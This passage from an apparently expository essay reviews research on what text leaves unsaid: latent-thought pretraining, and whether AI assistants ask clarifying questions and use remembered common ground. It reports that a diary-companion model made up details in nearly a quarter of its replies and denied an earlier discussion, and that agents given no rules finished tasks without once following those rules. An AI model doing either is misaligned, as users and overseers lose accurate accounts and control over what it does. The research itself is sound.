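| LLaVA-1.5 (counts and positions) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
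| PixMo (counts and positions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions (all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People supplied what the instructions asked for and mostly left out the rest. Requiring captions of at least 50 words roughly doubled the mentions of position and number, but produced no mentions of negation or time. People evidently leave out the obvious because they have no reason to state it, rather than because they lack room.

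It is less certain whether such captions would make a model much better. The researchers couldn't afford to collect them on a large scale, so they used existing counting questions to raise the share of counting examples in a small training set to 39 percent. Training on this set raised LLaVA's counting score from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, while the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 50.7 percent.

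Developers can also get captions from a language model, but these captions have some of the same omissions. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training data under instructions to mention counts and positions. It used words for these more often than COCO's crowdworkers did, but many of its statements were wrong, such as "left of" for something on the right.

### Writing out the thoughts behind a text

With text alone, a model can try to write down what the author didn't. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, start from a premise much like Saba's. They describe web text as "the compressed final outcome of a verbose human thought process". But they conclude that a model could learn more from the text if something decompressed it first. They treat the author's thoughts as a latent variable and estimate them in words, as follows:

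1. Split each document into passages of about eight sentences.
2. Show GPT-4o-mini a passage and the three before it, and ask for the thoughts that led to the passage, including "the missing background knowledge".
3. Insert these thoughts before or after the passage, at random, between markers that separate them from the original text.
4. Train a model on the result by ordinary next-word prediction. When the thoughts come first, it learns to use them to predict the passage. When they come second, it learns to infer them from the passage.
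5. In a test, let the model write its own thoughts between the markers before it answers.

One of their documents explains a statistical method and says that centering the data "is necessary", but gives no good reason. The inserted thoughts explain that the variances the method relies on would be misleading without centering.

They tried this on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. The scores below are percentages on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

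| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| About 17 times as many pages, without repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Its paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The original pages with thoughts inserted | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The inserted thoughts improved the model more than a much larger supply of ordinary pages did. But paraphrases with reasoning account for about two thirds of the gain on MATH, so much of the benefit came from training on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning in any form. GPT-4o-mini is also far more capable than the model being trained and got much of its own knowledge from text, so to that extent the experiment only passed knowledge from one language model to another.

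Ruan and colleagues therefore also had a model write thoughts for its own training. It began with a small set of examples from GPT-4o-mini. After that, it wrote four candidates for each passage, and the program kept one at random, favoring those with a high weight:

w = P(thought) × P(passage | thought) / Q(thought | passage)

The first two factors favor a thought that is plausible in itself and makes the passage more probable. Dividing by Q, the probability that the model would write the thought after seeing the passage, corrects for the model's tendency to produce some thoughts more often than others. Suppose Horace has unpacked the picnic supplies and the passage is "The beer was warm". With invented numbers, "the supplies included beer" might have a probability of 0.2 and give the passage a probability of 0.01, while "Horace works at a brewery" might have a probability of 0.01 and give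 the passage a probability of 0.02. If the model is equally likely to write either thought, the first gets ten times the weight. This is close to Hobbs's search for the lowest-cost explanation, except that nobody has to set the costs by hand.

The model then trained on the text with the chosen thoughts, and the new model wrote thoughts for the next round. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and beat those of models trained on the same pages without thoughts, even when both used the same computing power. On GSM8K, scores fell over successive rounds when the model was given only a few solved examples, possibly because training on so much mathematical text had made it worse at understanding ordinary English. The drop disappeared after extra training on such problems.

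In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used a simpler method on a larger scale. They added a model's commentary to the end of each document and trained a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. This model scored 50.1 percent on GSM8K and 21.8 percent on MATH, while a model trained on the same amount of text without commentary scored 19.2 and 9.1 percent. They estimate that the method needs a third as much training text to reach a given level of performance.

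The gain was smaller on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where accuracy rose from 66.5 to 75.0 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 150 times as much text, scored 83.5 percent on BoolQ but did worse than the new model on MATH. So the commentary made up for missing text much better in mathematics than in reading. The instructions may be one reason. Wang and colleagues asked for an expert's thoughts on the complex parts of a document and added "Skip trivial details," but Saba's missing text consists largely of such details.

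*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) extends the idea by having a stronger model insert thoughts throughout the training text, then using reinforcement learning with a judge model to make the thoughts more useful. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) applies the approach to software, reconstructing the planning and the sequence of steps that could have produced a finished codebase.

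The best evidence about ordinary text comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues' *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). They took 164,000 general web documents, cut each into pieces, and had Llama 3.1 8B write a rationale leading from each piece to the next. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the expanded versions. With 32 rationales per document, the model predicted new web text as well as they would expect from one trained on 1.8 times as much real text. With simple paraphrases instead of rationales, the figure was 1.48 times. Average accuracy on three tests, one about everyday physical tasks and two about school science, rose by 9 percent with rationales and 5 percent with paraphrases.

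The model that wrote the rationales was again much stronger than the one that learned from them. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because a student model five times larger benefited even more. They also discuss the common objection that a model can't learn from text it wrote itself, since that text contains no information the model didn't start with. They reply by citing cases where models did improve this way. In one, Llama 3.1 8B got better at answering factual questions after training on its own paraphrases.

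The objection and the results are compatible. Writing out what an alibi takes for granted, for example, turns an implication of the text into a sentence the model can learn from directly. But writing out implications can't recover facts that the corpus contains no evidence of, such as which shoe people put on first. Researchers could get those facts by asking a crowdworker.

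## Can a system share common ground with the person it is talking to?

Crowdworkers can supply general knowledge, such as which shoe people put on first, but not what two particular people talked about last week. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) gives the example of a user who told Luke, an AI diary companion, that they would relax with the music Luke had recommended. In earlier sessions, Luke had suggested Bruno Mars for something upbeat and four Japanese musicians for something calmer. If the user asked a friend to put that music on, even a friend who knew a lot about music could not tell what to play without knowing what Luke had suggested.

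Knowledge that two people share from an earlier conversation is part of what Clark called personal common ground. A training corpus can't contain a conversation that takes place after training, and few corpora contain private conversations. A system can still receive this knowledge as text if someone adds the earlier conversation to its prompt, or it can ask the person.

### How people build common ground

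Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" for the work people do to make sure they have understood each other. In one of their recorded conversations, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan hasn't managed to ask his question until Barbara has understood it. He presents an utterance, and she accepts it by giving evidence that she understands, here after checking a word.

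Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. A listener can provide it by saying "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by making a suitable reply. A reply can also expose a misunderstanding, as when Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where he should meet him. If every acknowledgment had to be acknowledged in turn, no conversation would end, but an answer or a steady gaze doesn't need separate confirmation.

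How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Someone writing down a book's reference number repeats "F six two" and waits for a "yes", but this kind of checking would be tiresome in gossip.

Clark and Brennan point out that speakers often don't plan utterances their hearers will understand at once, though Grice's maxims suggest they should. For example, a speaker says "That tree has, uh, uh", and the listener supplies "tentworms". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) say in *Referring as a collaborative process* that people try to minimize their joint effort. A rough description and a quick question can take less work than a perfect description.

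This adds another kind of missing text to the kind Saba describes. Speakers leave out what their hearers know or can infer, but they also leave out some things their hearers don't know and can't infer, because the hearers can ask about them. A listener who never asks will miss these things, no matter how much they have read.

### How often models check

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, used 300 conversations in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the conversation up to that point. Its messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to contain an acknowledgment, a follow-up question or a request for clarification. When a student said she was the leader of her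 class, "like the president or mayor", the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulated her.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The assistants asked for clarification in 2 percent of their turns, while users did so in 6 percent of theirs and corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent. Problems tended to persist. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's message signaled a problem rose from 12 to 30 percent if their previous message had signaled one.

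In a third set of conversations, a person played the assistant, and users made corrections in only 3 percent of turns. But the human assistants also rarely asked for clarification, doing so in 2 percent of their turns. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but asking few questions evidently doesn't have to lead to frequent corrections. It matters more whether listeners ask when they need to.

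To test this, the researchers selected 1,740 opening messages, some where a model predicted that the user would run into trouble or ask for more, and others where it predicted neither. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a question only 2 percent of the time when one was needed, and correctly didn't ask 96 percent of the time when none was needed. The standard is debatable, since the test expects a clarifying question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people would rather have an answer.

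A model that answers when it should have asked a question may lack the information it needs and fail to detect that, may have the information but not use it, or may have learned in training that answering is rewarded more than asking.

### When the information is missing

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek V4, as agents that carry out computer tasks with tools. They wrote full instructions for 48 tasks, then removed or blurred the goal, the context or the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. The agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with full instructions and 12.5 percent without a stated goal.

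When the agents weren't given the rules, they finished about as many tasks as before, but no run both finished the task and followed the rules. A cautious agent might have guessed some of the rules. It couldn't have learned the rest from any amount of reading, because they applied only to that task, and a human newcomer wouldn't have known them either.

Asking can recover much of what is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks and let the agents put questions to a simulated user who knew them. The table shows the percentage of 100 tasks that some of the models completed at least once in three attempts:

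| Model | Full instructions | Details removed | Details removed, could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |

Sometimes a system can guess what one person wants from what most people want. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements that developers might have for a travel adviser, a program that explains code and one that writes product descriptions. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met a requirement at least 98 percent of the time even when the prompt left it out. They reached that rate most often for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and least often, in 22.9 percent of cases, for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning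 about the weather.

These guesses are unreliable because they depend on habits that change from one model to the next. An update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. Developers who had relied on skimmable answers without asking for them might not have noticed the change. Writing down every requirement didn't fully solve the problem, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew.

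### When the information is there

Assistants can carry information from one conversation to the next. In the simplest design, which *PersistBench* (2026) describes, the system stores short statements about the user and puts them all into the prompt of each new chat. The model can then process personal common ground like any other text.

Luke had this advantage because its model, GPT-4.1-mini, had every earlier session in its prompt. Yet when the user mentioned the music, Luke replied only that this sounded like "a perfect way to unwind". When the researchers asked which Japanese artists it had recommended, it named all four.

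Sumida and colleagues found this pattern throughout a four-month study with 40 users. They collected 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation or tested Luke's memory of one. With the full history, the model answered 78.8 percent of direct questions about the relevant facts, but its ordinary replies mentioned only 7.9 percent of those facts.

That gap overstates the failure. A user who remembers Luke's recommendations doesn't need a list of them, and giving one would go against Grice's maxim. A fairer measure is the share of replies that showed any memory of the topic, which was only 22.2 percent with the full history. Some failures were clear, as when a user asked about an earlier conversation on Brittany, and Luke denied that they had discussed it. The model made up details in nearly a quarter of its replies.

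The researchers also had the model list the relevant details before replying. In 37 of the 48 cases where the list was right, the reply still left those details out, so the model could find the information but didn't use it. Newer models did better. Given only a summary of past sessions, GPT-5.5 showed some memory of the topic in 53.4 percent of replies and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.9 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Adding more of the history made little difference to any of them.

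Information is harder to use when the user has only implied it. In *CUE-Mem* (2026), which uses invented users, systems with the full history correctly answered 72 to 77 percent of questions that relied on explicit clues but about 38 percent of those that relied on implicit ones.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models build common ground over a longer exchange. The study adapted Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment into a game played by text. One player sees pictures of 12 baskets in a set order and describes them, and the other must pick them out of 16 and put them in the same order. The pair plays four rounds with the same baskets.

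Human pairs got about 80 percent right in the first round and over 90 percent in the last, and they used fewer words each time. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent", and someone in another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", a phrase that only someone who had been there would understand.

When one GPT-5.2 model described baskets to another, accuracy fell from 92 percent to 77 percent. The models used about three times as many words as people did in the first round, and they used no fewer in later rounds. Human players confirmed a choice with "got it", while the model repeated the whole description, such as "the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles". When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy dropped by about 15 points a round. The model sometimes lost track of the order and kept adding new words to descriptions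 that had already worked.

Here the model checked too much instead of too little, though it had the whole conversation in its prompt. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it showed "no hint of any ability to build common ground". That may be too strong, because they had turned off its step-by-step reasoning to keep replies fast. With reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 models reached 92 or 100 percent accuracy in the last round. The loss of accuracy may therefore have had more to do with the reasoning setting than with how the model learned language, though the pairs played at most two games at each setting and were still wordy.

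### When training rewards answers

The first study by Shaikh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the missing questions. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on example answers, then on people's or other models' judgments of which of two answers is better. The researchers put a small open model, Mistral 7B, through both stages. Training on example answers had no clear effect on how well the model's questions and acknowledgments matched those of people at the same point in a conversation, but training on judgments made the match steadily worse.

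The training data may explain why, since 13.8 percent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. Someone comparing two single replies can see that a question delays the answer, but not how much it would improve the next reply. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites work that tries to correct this by simulating later turns of the conversation before judging the reply.

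If reluctance is the problem, models should notice that something is unclear more often than they ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three films. Most models recognized 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when given only the question, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5 percent of the time.

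That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. In some cases where they seemed to recognize ambiguity, they may have said "ambiguous" just because someone raised the possibility. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

Experiments with newer models show more directly that how often a model asks questions depends on circumstances a developer can change. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer its questions or that the user was very busy. Over 300 attempts at the same tasks, it asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting and 124 when told the user was busy. In *AM-Bench*, the software that connected a model to its tools affected how often it asked more than the choice of model did. When instructions were incomplete, agents using one such program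 asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of runs, while agents using the other three did so in 8.5 to 10.7 percent.

Training can also make a system ask more questions without asking them indiscriminately. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases, including clear ones. The agent learned this from examples, so the earlier reluctance to ask can't be a limit on statistical learning itself. Prompting alone is less precise. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more, it put follow-up questions in 42 percent of its emotional support messages, compared with 28 percent for people, and often in different places than people did.

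Reluctance is only part of the explanation. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles they could solve only by asking for missing facts. Suppose an animal can swim and may be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough to identify the shark, but identifying the penguin also takes questions about eggs and feathers. In logic puzzles with two missing facts, the models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

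The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, often stopped asking questions too soon. They could solve the logic puzzles when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so reasoning from those facts wasn't the obstacle. Telling the models how many facts were missing only slightly improved their choice of which ones to ask for.
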